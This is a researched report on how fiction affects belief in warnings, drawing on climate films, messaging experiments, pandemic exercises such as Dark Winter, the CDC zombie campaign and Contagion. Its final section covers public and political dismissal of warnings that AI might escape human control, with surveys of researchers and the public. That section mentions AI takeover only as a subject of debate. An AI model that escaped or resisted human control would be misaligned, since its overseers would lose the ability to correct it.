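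Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, compared five studies of the film and pointed out that none had investigated whether viewers acted differently because of it. Some evidence suggests that they looked for information. Hart and Leiserowitz counted visits to six websites about global warming and found higher traffic from 10 days before the release to 19 days after it. Some organisations missed the first part of this period because they put up their pages only on the day the film opened. Advertising and news coverage may have sent people to these sites as much as the film did.

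Howell followed viewers for longer in a study of *The Age of Stupid* (2009), which combines documentary footage with a story set in a ruined world in 2055. She surveyed 241 people at a cinema in Edinburgh before and after the film, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. Viewers left the cinema more motivated and more confident that they could act on climate change, but both effects had gone by the last survey, though some viewers reported changing their behaviour. However, 82 percent had been "very concerned" about climate change before the film, and more than a third were already active in a group campaigning on it.

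An experiment with written fiction had a similar result. For *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, Leiserowitz and colleagues randomly assigned people to read a short story about climate change or an unrelated one. The climate stories slightly strengthened people's beliefs and attitudes about global warming, but a month later the differences were no longer statistically significant. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the cinema surveys. The result also suggests that any persuasive effect of a single story will not last long unless something else reminds people of the subject.

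### Dire messages about the climate

A film full of scientific errors cannot show whether an accurate but frightening message would also make people doubt the danger. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They suspected that dire warnings would put off people who strongly believe in a just world, where people get what they deserve. Climate change threatens children who did nothing to cause it, so accepting the warning would mean giving up some of that belief.

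In one experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read one of two articles that opened with the same facts about global warming. One went on to describe devastation, and the other possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the dire version and less sceptical after the hopeful one. In a second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested either a just or an unjust world, then watched videos that showed global warming as a threat to children. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

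Readers of the dire article may have doubted the danger because it seemed too unfair to be real. Adults who have to answer quickly make a related mistake when they call immoral acts impossible. But the dire article also offered fewer remedies, so the students may have reacted to having nothing they could do, which also weakens fear appeals about health. Both experiments were small, and the effect depended on what readers already believed, so the results do not support the common advice that frightening messages about the climate backfire with everybody.

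Experiments with other designs have given conflicting results. Howell (2014), in *Using the transtheoretical model of behavioural change to understand the processes*, cites studies in which people felt more positive about climate action after reading about what it could achieve than after reading about the harm inaction would do. But Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), found that good news about progress in cutting emissions made people see less risk, which weakened their motivation to act. In *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals* (2020), Brandi Morris and colleagues varied only the ending of a message. Pessimistic endings made climate change seem riskier, especially to political moderates and conservatives, who would be expected to reject such endings first if gloomy messages generally backfired.

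The largest test of such messages is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues. They tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style to provoke negative emotions. The most effective intervention depended on the outcome measured.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase |
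|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to the person's own life | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Effort to plant trees | None | None |

The researchers measured effort with a tedious number-searching task, having real trees planted in return for completed pages. No intervention made people do more of this task, and several made them do less. A gloomy message may therefore spread widely online without getting people to do anything that takes time. The benefits were also largely limited to people who already accepted that climate change was real, so none of the 11 interventions offers much help with listeners who think the danger is absurd.

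This experiment did not repeat Feinberg and Willer's design, and an average over 63 countries could hide a backfire among people with strong beliefs in a just world. But it does make a large general backfire unlikely. The effects on belief were so small that a speaker's choice between hope and gloom probably matters little.

### Telling people about tipping points

Rob Bellamy's *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* (2023) found that awareness of tipping points was low among the British public and that many people doubted humanity would deal with them effectively. A speaker who uses the term "tipping point" may therefore have to explain it, and the explanation introduces the idea of sudden, irreversible change that *The Day After Tomorrow* made look ridiculous.

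Explaining tipping points does not seem to make people more sceptical, but it adds little to an ordinary warning. In *Tipping points ahead?* (2022), Felix Formanski and colleagues gave 493 people predictions of either steady or abrupt climate change. Both groups then saw climate change as riskier, by about the same amount on average. In *Missing the (tipping) point* (2024), Christina Nadeau and colleagues found that information about tipping points raised concern in Norway modestly more than general information about climate change did.

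Both experiments used sober descriptions, without frozen cities. If the idea of abrupt change alone had lowered perceived probability in Germany, these descriptions should also have made people more doubtful. They did not, which suggests that the film's ice age and extreme speed of change lowered perceived probability more than the idea of a threshold did. The comparison is loose because the experiments took place nearly two decades after the film, when far more people had heard about melting ice sheets and extreme weather.

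People may respond more strongly when a graph shows a sudden change. Grace Liu and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). Some people saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures rising gradually over several decades. Others saw a graph of whether the town's lake froze each winter, which reflected the same warming. Those who saw the lake graph thought climate change had affected the town more, apparently because they perceived an abrupt shift. The loss of winter ice on a lake is also familiar and believable, so it may give people an image of change that does not remind them of a film.

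Some climate scientists would prefer to use the term "tipping point" less. Robert Kopp and colleagues argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) that it covers too many different processes and that uncertain, distant thresholds are a poor way to motivate policy. An experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg supports part of this argument. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), groups played a game in which they lost money unless they jointly contributed enough to avoid a catastrophe. Groups that knew fairly precisely how much was enough usually cooperated and avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold was very uncertain, people left the contributing to others, and catastrophe usually followed.

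The players had no reason to find the danger absurd and knew that the threshold existed, but uncertainty about where it lay was enough to stop them from cooperating. Estimates of the AMOC's threshold range from 1.4 to 8°C of warming, and van Westen and colleagues' simulations suggest that it also depends on how fast the planet warms. A speaker could make the warning more motivating by naming a single temperature, but would be claiming knowledge that oceanographers do not have.

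## Pandemic preparedness and the deliberate use of fiction

Pandemics are known to happen, whereas scientists are unsure whether the Atlantic circulation has ever collapsed. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and most adults today lived through COVID-19. Someone who warns of a pandemic only has to show that the next one could be worse, or could come from a laboratory. American officials have also deliberately used fictional outbreaks to train one another and get the public's attention. Their experience helps show whether a familiar danger loses credibility when its extreme form sounds like a film.

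### A president reads a thriller

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) depicts an attack on Americans with an engineered virus. Martha Crenshaw, a terrorism scholar quoted in *Time*, wrote in 2006 that President Clinton met scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 "as a result of having read" the novel. The next month, Clinton announced a plan to stockpile medicines and vaccines for civilians, and Congress provided $51 million to begin.

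The link to a novel made the policy easy to mock. In *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998*, the cartoonist Rall (1998) drew Clinton finding the book "far more frightening than the memo", and joked that a Stephen King story had inspired the Hubble telescope. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the spending an exaggerated response to science fiction, although it said only that the novel had "apparently" inspired the policy "at least in part".

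In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Clinton told the two New York Times reporters how he had become interested in the subject. He first mentioned a series of terrorist attacks, including the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and the size of the old Soviet weapons programmes. He then brought up the novel, which had impressed him partly because Preston's sources seemed credible. He had also consulted genome researchers and other experts. His national security adviser had joked that day that nobody around Clinton had thought about the subject when he began talking about it six years earlier, well before the novel came out.

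Clinton had reason to play the book down by then, since critics had been laughing about it for months. But ABC-CLIO, a reference publisher, also says only that his orders on terrorism were "perhaps" based on the novel and a nonfiction book about epidemics, and it dates the first of them to 1994. The novel probably helped bring about the April 1998 meeting, but there is much less evidence that it created the policy.

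The novel's virus was not very believable. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg is said to have advised Preston to replace the anthrax in his original story with a less plausible engineered germ, and Time reports that critics quickly debunked the result. A reader could reject the virus and still ask whether hospitals had enough medicine for an ordinary attack, as Clinton seems roughly to have done.

In the interview, Clinton also said it was highly likely that some group would attempt or threaten a chemical or biological attack within a few years, but told people they "probably shouldn't be too worried" about their own city in the near term. He wanted officials to prepare without frightening everyone else. He said he would be the happiest man on Earth if nothing had happened in 20 years and critics called him "a kook". In the autumn of 2001, anthrax sent in letters killed five people. The FBI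 later blamed an American government scientist, so Clinton was right to expect an attack but probably wrong to expect it from a terrorist group.

### Dark Winter

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which officials sit around a table and respond to an invented crisis. The organisers give each player a job and reveal the story in stages, so the players must make decisions before they know what comes next. Unlike a film audience, they have to settle practical details, such as how many doses of vaccine to send to each state.

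Dark Winter, held at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001, is probably the most famous of these exercises. Former senior officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), divides the game into three segments, each opening with briefings. Players also received memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the players were already dealing with tension over Taiwan and a crisis in southwest Asia when doctors confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City.

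In the scenario, the United States had about 12 million doses of vaccine, far too few for everyone. The players had to decide whether to concentrate the vaccine around known cases or spread it more widely, and whether to keep some for soldiers. Each decision raised another problem, such as who had the authority to restrict travel. Over about two weeks of simulated time, the disease spread to 16,000 people in 25 states and to 15 other countries (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism*, 2002).

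*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002), written by the organisers, describes the exercise's purpose as examining the challenges that senior officials would face after a biological attack. An exercise can do that, but it cannot estimate how likely an attack is, because the organisers decide in advance that one will happen and how bad it will be. In Dark Winter each infected person passed smallpox to about ten others, which some experts considered far too many, so the number of cases was weak evidence about a real attack. The confusion over who could restrict travel was better evidence, since it would matter in a milder epidemic too.

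Nunn told a House committee a month later that the country's lack of preparation was "a real emergency". But Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, reports that most of those who heard about the exercise were not terribly alarmed, since it was only a simulation. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. The government then ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American.

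The terrorist attacks that killed thousands of Americans and the anthrax letters that followed explain this change better than Dark Winter, which some accounts credit. The attacks and letters came between August and October, while the exercise was the same in both months. Dark Winter probably influenced which danger officials thought of next, just as asteroid scientists had a plan ready when a comet hit Jupiter. It may also have led officials to worry about smallpox more than the evidence justified.

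The health workers who were asked to take the vaccine were harder to convince. In December 2002 the government announced a plan to vaccinate up to about 500,000 of them, but fewer than 40,000 had volunteered by the end of the following year. Health workers knew that smallpox was real and deadly, but many thought an attack was unlikely, and the vaccine's side effects were certain to harm a few of them.

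A realistic exercise can cause suspicion as well as disbelief. If a similar crisis follows, people may suspect the organisers instead of crediting their foresight. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins centre and two partners held Event 201, an exercise about a new coronavirus that spread around the world. When a real one appeared weeks later, people online claimed the organisers had known about it or planned it, and in January 2020 the centre had to explain that it had not made a prediction.

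### The zombie apocalypse

In May 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published advice on surviving a zombie attack. Khan (2011), in *Preparedness 101*, told readers that they might laugh now, then explained how to assemble an emergency kit and choose a place for the family to meet. The same supplies would be useful in a hurricane or a pandemic. The idea came from Twitter, where the agency had asked people what they were prepared for and some had answered "zombies". *Going Viral* (Silver, 2012), a presentation by a CDC communication specialist, lists the aims as raising awareness, reaching new audiences and keeping costs low.

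The campaign cost $87. Traffic to the blog rose from fewer than 80 page views an hour to more than 30,000, and the servers crashed. The post had 2.3 million page views within a week, according to the National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015). *Zombies Gone Viral*, a case study that Silver co-wrote, puts the eventual audience at nearly 5 million. Typical posts on the blog had 1,000 to 3,000 views a month. Silver also gives an estimate of 3.6 billion viewers through the news media, about half of the world's population at the time, so the figure must count many people repeatedly.

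In *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign* (2015), Julia Daisy Fraustino and Liang Ma tested whether the CDC's zombie post made people more likely to prepare. They randomly assigned 232 college students to read either the zombie message or the same text with natural disasters in place of zombies. Some saw it as a blog post and others as a newsletter. Students who read about zombies had weaker intentions to get a kit, make a plan, be prepared, or look for more information. The medium made no difference, according to Cision's *Walking dead gone viral*.

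Other experiments also found that zombies gave the message no advantage with people who were already reading it, but their results differed on whether zombies did harm. Kruvand and Bryant (2015), in *Zombie Apocalypse*, asked whether the campaign could inform young people and prompt them to act. Carolina Angles' *Zombie Preparedness* (2017) found no significant difference on a preparedness survey between undergraduates who saw the zombie material and those who saw the CDC's traditional material. In *The persuasive efficacy of real versus salient hazard scenarios* (2018), people read about either zombies or a real danger (a hurricane, tornado or earthquake). Those who read about a real danger had more positive attitudes to preparing, knew more about it, and were more willing to do it.

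Fraustino and Ma think that joking about a disaster makes it seem trivial. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of the humor from the effect of the fiction, because the zombie version contained both. A serious story about an invented virus might have had a different effect. The students also had no reason to doubt that hurricanes happen, so the zombies are unlikely to have weakened their intentions to prepare by making real disasters seem impossible.

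These experiments also leave out the campaign's main advantage, its ability to attract readers. The researchers gave everyone a message to read, but outside the laboratory hardly anyone reads ordinary advice about emergency kits. The table compares the two kinds of post using the CDC's traffic figures and invented figures for the share of readers who act.

| | Ordinary post | Zombie post |
|---|---|---|
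| Page views | 3,000 in a month | 2.3 million in a week |
| Share of views that lead to a kit (invented) | 5% | 1% |
| Kits | 150 | 23,000 |

In this example, the zombie post would lead to more kits even if its readers were only a fifth as likely to act. It would lead to fewer only if less than about 1 view in 15,000 resulted in a kit. But nobody counted the kits, and some of the 2.3 million views may have come from people who read the post for the joke and did nothing to prepare.

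National surveys cannot fill this gap. *Attitudes, Motivators, and Barriers to Emergency Preparedness Using the 2016 Styles Survey* found that about 40 percent of American adults said they were prepared for a disaster, compared with 25 percent who said they were well prepared in a survey from 2006 to 2010. The surveys used different questions and reached people in different ways, and much else happened between them, so the increase is poor evidence that the zombie campaign worked.

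Some evidence supports the campaign's premise that preparing for one emergency helps with others. *The Positive Influence of Individual-Level Disaster Preparedness* uses federal surveys from 2021 to 2023 and finds that people who had taken at least three steps to prepare for disasters were more likely to be prepared for a pandemic. However, this may be because cautious people prepare for everything.

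Few people seem to have thought the CDC's zombie post foolish. Calisher (2021), in *We can reject a zombie apocalypse*, recalls only a handful of critics, who objected to spending public money on it. Cheek, in *Zombie Ent(r)ailments In Risk Communication*, makes the more serious objection that the apocalyptic theme undermined what the campaign was trying to teach. A collapsed society full of monsters is a poor model for most disasters, in which people need help from neighbours. The CDC eventually retired the post. Dalhousie University's *The CDC Is No Longer Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* notes that interest in it had risen again in 2021, but suggests that the joke was less funny to people living through a pandemic.

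### Why people discounted COVID-19

In 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials took part in a federal exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an outbreak of an influenza virus that came from China and killed 586,000 Americans. The government was still slow to act in the first two months of 2020, but there is little sign that the people in charge delayed because they thought a pandemic impossible.

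President Trump publicly compared the new virus to ordinary flu, but on 7 February he told the journalist Bob Woodward that it was deadlier than even "strenuous flus". In March he told Woodward that he had wanted to "play it down" to avoid a panic. When Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned on 25 February that the disruption to everyday life might be severe, the stock market fell and her warning reportedly angered the president. The giggle factor had made officials afraid of looking silly, but in this case they had reason to fear being blamed for causing alarm.

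Many people accepted that the COVID-19 epidemic was real but thought it would mostly affect others. Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues surveyed 1,591 Americans during the first week of the pandemic for *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour* (2020). Over the week, respondents became more aware of the danger and took precautions more often, but they underestimated their own risk of infection.

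People also misjudged how fast an epidemic grows. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, about 100,000 will be infected after a month. Someone who expects 100 new infections every three days would predict about 1,100. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in March 2020 that Americans tended to make this kind of mistake, and that correcting it increased support for social distancing. Because this was an experiment, it is stronger causal evidence than most of what researchers know about those weeks. Low counts of confirmed cases were also misleading in the United States, because the CDC's first tests were faulty and laboratories could test few patients.

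Knowing about earlier epidemics did not always help, because people could compare the new one with the wrong case. Comparing COVID-19 with seasonal flu made it seem manageable. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because it had planned mainly for influenza. Kates had found a similar mistake among people living on flood plains.

South Korea had a more useful precedent. A 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, had killed 38 people there. *Psychological and Behavioral Responses in South Korea During the Early Stages* found that people thought the risk from COVID-19 was high and that many were taking precautions and keeping their distance from others. Memories of MERS may explain this, but South Korea also had a large COVID-19 outbreak earlier than most countries, and its government tested many more people.

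Past false alarms are also a plausible cause. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. In 2009 the World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic that was milder than many had feared, and critics accused it of exaggerating. These episodes gave people a reason to wait and see, but South Koreans had also lived through the 2009 pandemic. Personal optimism and misjudged growth have more evidence behind them, because researchers measured them while the virus was spreading. None of their studies tested whether people had discounted the warnings because they sounded like a film.

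### *Contagion* and the horror fans

In Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion* (2011), a virus that kills within days spreads around the world while scientists look for a vaccine. Ian Lipkin, a virus expert who advised the production, wrote in The New York Times, "Is this fiction? Yes. Is it real? Absolutely." He had worked in Beijing during the SARS outbreak of 2003 and recognised the city's empty streets in the film.

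In *Going Viral*, Blakley and Shin surveyed 1,007 people, about half of whom had seen *Contagion*. They matched viewers with non-viewers who were equally likely to have watched it, based on eight characteristics such as sex and reasons for watching films about social issues. Viewers answered more questions about viral pandemics correctly and were more likely to know that viruses mutate. Their opinion of the CDC was much the same as non-viewers', and they were no more likely to think equal access to vaccines for everyone was important.

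The study cannot show whether the film made people more worried about a pandemic, because worry was one of the eight characteristics the researchers used to match people. A company that co-financed the film also paid for the study. Most respondents came from that company's newsletter and Facebook pages, so they were unusually interested in films with a social message.

The survey ran during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, so the researchers added questions about it. Of the roughly 180 people who answered, 45 percent said the outbreak had made them more afraid of a global pandemic, but only 6 percent had done anything to protect themselves. Taking no precautions may have been sensible, since Ebola posed very little danger to most Americans.

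In early 2020, *Contagion* rose from the 270th to the second most popular title in its studio's catalogue. For *Catharsis Through Cinema*, Testoni, Rossi and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 Italians who had watched films or series about epidemics during the lockdown, including six who chose *Contagion*. Some wanted information they could not find in the news. One woman had already read a lot about the virus but hoped the film "could add something important". A man became anxious while watching but thought the film might give others faith in a cure, because it was "the exact copy of what is happening right now".

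The film's resemblance to the epidemic made the film more believable to these viewers, rather than making the epidemic less believable. They already knew the epidemic was real when they compared the two, whereas someone who hears a warning before anything has happened can compare it only with the film. The Italian viewers had also chosen to watch, so they would not have included people who found such films ridiculous.

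A film's errors can mislead people who trust it. McGuire (2021), in *COVID-19, Contagion, and Vaccine Optimism*, argues that *Contagion* presents vaccination as the natural end of a pandemic, with the public putting its doubts aside once a vaccine arrives. Health officials who expected the public to react this way would have done too little to persuade people to get vaccinated. McGuire analyses the film's story and does not measure its effect on officials or viewers.

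Frightening films may also help people cope. Coltan Scrivner and colleagues surveyed 310 people early in the pandemic, according to Penn State, where one of them taught. In the Nautilus article *Horror Fans Have More Fun During a Pandemic*, they report that horror fans were less anxious and irritable than others and slept better. The same was true of fans of films about zombies, alien invasions and the apocalypse, who also felt more prepared, as did people who had seen many pandemic films.

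The researchers suggest that such films let people practise dealing with fear. They controlled for personality, but people who enjoy being frightened may still have been calmer to begin with. Feeling prepared is also different from having food and medicine in the house. If they are right, a film could lower someone's distress without changing how likely they think a disaster is.

### Engineered pathogens and mirror life

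An artificial pandemic probably sounds less like fiction now than it did before COVID-19. Early in 2020, many scientists and journalists dismissed the idea that the virus had come from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory. By March 2023, about two thirds of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll thought the idea was definitely or probably true, although scientists still disagreed. In May 2025, President Trump ordered tighter restrictions on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. People who believe the virus escaped from a laboratory by accident may still doubt that terrorists could engineer a plague, but they have one less reason to call that possibility absurd.

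Writers still present the danger through stories. Annie Jacobsen's book *Biological War: A Scenario* describes an attack with a biological weapon and how badly prepared the United States is for one. Liptak's review of it, *Pathogen induced collapse*, opens with the story of Clinton being disturbed by *The Cobra Event* and asking his staff about the country's defences. Liptak leaves out the Soviet programmes and the Tokyo attack, which Clinton himself mentioned first.

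Mirror life is a stranger idea than anything in Preston's novel. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form. Scientists may eventually be able to build a bacterium from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread widely and cause a catastrophe. They thought it would take at least a decade to make one, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

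The warning about mirror cells sounds like science fiction, and no one can point to a previous case. Other scientists still took it seriously enough to hold a conference on the subject at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. Several features of the warning made people more likely to listen. The group that issued it included two Nobel laureates, and some members had once hoped to create mirror cells themselves, so they were arguing against their own research. The group also published a technical report of about 300 pages that explained its reasoning step by step, so sceptics could check it.

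Scientists who study mirror-image molecules have worried that the alarm could hold back useful work, since some of these molecules might make longer-lasting medicines. They disagree mainly about which research to stop, and many accept that nobody should build a living mirror cell. The warning has also been easier to act on than the early warnings about COVID-19, because most people lose nothing by giving up an organism that nobody can make yet, whereas in March 2020 governments had to close schools and businesses.

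## Science fiction as an objection to AI warnings

Almost everyone who hears that AI might escape human control can name a film in which it does, such as *The Terminator*, whereas no film has made mirror bacteria famous. Some politicians and commentators bring up killer robots when they dismiss warnings about AI. But when researchers asked ordinary Americans why they disagreed with such a warning, hardly any mentioned fiction, and far more said that other problems were more important.

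### Who brings up science fiction

Some of the first people to warn about AI mentioned fiction themselves. Around 1951 the computer scientist Alan Turing said in a lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control eventually, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, wrote about a machine much cleverer than any person. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed how to keep it under control, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

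Later computer scientists used the resemblance to science fiction to play down the danger. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by many leading AI scientists. It called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. In a Noema essay that year, Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal and other AI researchers called the rise of a superintelligent AI that threatens humanity "a well-known Hollywood plotline".

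Similar dismissals followed Coxon's post in September 2026. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 14 September President Trump told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". A week later he mocked people who say "that robots are going to attack us", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Coxon had warned about AI systems that improve themselves, but Trump spoke of robots, which are easier to ridicule. He also claimed that the same people had once said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years, so he was accusing them of a false alarm as well as an absurd idea.

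The conservative site The Patriot Post granted in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026) that some stories have foreseen the future, but told readers that they were not living in "the plot of The Terminator". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and said that the fears were "not grounded on science" (quoted in Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

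Other speakers used fiction without denying the danger. Coxon told Fox News that the technology was "basically out of science fiction" and argued that countries therefore had to cooperate (quoted in The Daily Wire, 2026). Vice President JD Vance told the AI companies not to build a "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation, a comparison that blamed the companies and allowed that the danger could be real (Times of Oman, *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). Two days earlier he had said that there were "obviously risks to AI", but that the companies' pleas for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse" (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026).

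Like Vance, several powerful sceptics questioned the motives of those issuing warnings. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025). Hong (2026) quotes Huang as saying that AI leaders who issued warnings must have "ulterior reasons". Huang's own motives are open to the same question, because a slowdown would leave his company, Nvidia, with unsold chips.

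More than a dozen Republican lawmakers broke with Trump, telling the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

### The critics' case

The best argument against film-like warnings is that they can draw attention away from less dramatic harms, and it applies whether or not the warnings sound silly. Films need a villain, so they teach people to look for a machine that wants power. A program that unfairly turns down loan applications doesn't fit that description, but it may already be doing harm. Sridhar and her co-authors feared that a focus on rogue superintelligence would distract regulators, the public and other researchers from more pressing problems.

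Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks that companies benefit from this distraction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He says AI companies instead talk about future catastrophes, relying more on images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the CAIS statement's language about extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken the Act.

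This sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory but doesn't prove that anyone planned it, and he thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. The final Act also put extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which a strategy of avoiding regulation would have tried to prevent. Share prices fell on the prospect of less building when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). But Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and such warnings can also serve as advertising.

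The science writer Philip Ball calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he urges people to challenge it. Companies may well have spread the story, but they did not invent it. Turing and Good raised similar concerns earlier, and they had no AI products to sell. Ball also argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. That is a good reason to look for independent experts, some of whom are worried too.

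Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 people, they found that headlines about existential risk did not reduce concern about those harms. They studied members of the public, however, and the result may not apply to parliaments, which have limited time to address both kinds of risk.

The critics also have some support among AI researchers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. One respondent worried about how people would use much more "stupid" systems, not about a rogue AI like HAL 9000 or Skynet (the computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*). Another complained that people saw AI as evil, "as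 if we lived in a sci-fi movie". O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on the risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

The 3.4 percent looks less damning beside the other answers, since even the most common worry, malicious use, had only 10.6 percent. Bias had 4.5 percent, and another 4.0 percent named keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, which is what many of the extinction warnings are about. The question also measured priority, so a researcher who thought extinction fairly likely could still have named something else. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey treated researchers as able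 to predict the future. Both surveys may have attracted people with strong opinions, since most of those invited did not take part.

A critic can reject the film plot and still support outside intervention in AI companies. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls superintelligence a "fairy tale", but he wants such intervention because he thinks the companies are running reckless experiments in pursuit of it.

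### Why people disagreed in 2023

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* provides the best evidence on ordinary people's reasons. In an earlier survey, the research organisation had found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. In 2023 it showed the statement to 1,101 new people and asked them to explain their answers. Of these, 342 disagreed, and two researchers sorted their comments into themes. A comment could count under more than one theme.

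| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | A typical comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36.0% | Nuclear war and pandemics are much more serious |
| No extinction | 23.4% | Governments that misuse AI are the greater danger |
| Not yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Human control | 8.8% | AI will only do what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace AI |
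| Not capable | 5.0% | A computer has no consciousness or emotions |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | Those who worry watch too many films |

Only about ten people mentioned science fiction. Some of them used it to explain why others were afraid, which suggests they had already decided the fear was mistaken. On one simple reading of the table, the association with films matters little. This reading fits the survey in which calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" barely changed opposition to them.

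The statement probably made "other priorities" more common because it put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people felt the comparison trivialized the other dangers. But people also brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Younger respondents named other priorities more often than older ones (43.3 percent versus 27.8 percent).

The other reading is that films affect people who do not mention them. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold an opinion and may invent a reason when asked. The researchers also counted only what a comment stated outright. For example, the report lists a comment dismissing "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis" under human control. Many people in the "no extinction" group simply asserted that extinction would not happen, and a film could have made the idea seem ridiculous to them.

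If films caused every answer in the "no extinction" group as well as those in the science-fiction group, they would account for about a quarter of the people who disagreed, or roughly 8 percent of everyone who took the survey. That estimate is generous, since some of these people gave other reasons. Films might also explain some of the "not yet" answers, as the Budapest students who had picked up film plots often accepted a machine takeover but put it a century or more away. Even so, films seem unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because so many people said they cared more about something else.

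The survey may have missed a weaker effect among people who agreed. Someone can endorse the CAIS statement but, because it sounds like a film, never mention it to friends or write to a politician about it. Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the comments of those who agreed.

### Robots in the news

Editors can remind readers of films through the pictures they choose, even when the article's text does not. In September 2026 Raw Story illustrated both its report on Trump's robot remarks and its account of sceptical Republicans with the same photograph of Melania Trump walking beside a humanoid robot. Axios illustrated its article on the same dispute with a picture of Trump hugging a giant cursor arrow, which is closer to the software the warnings describe.

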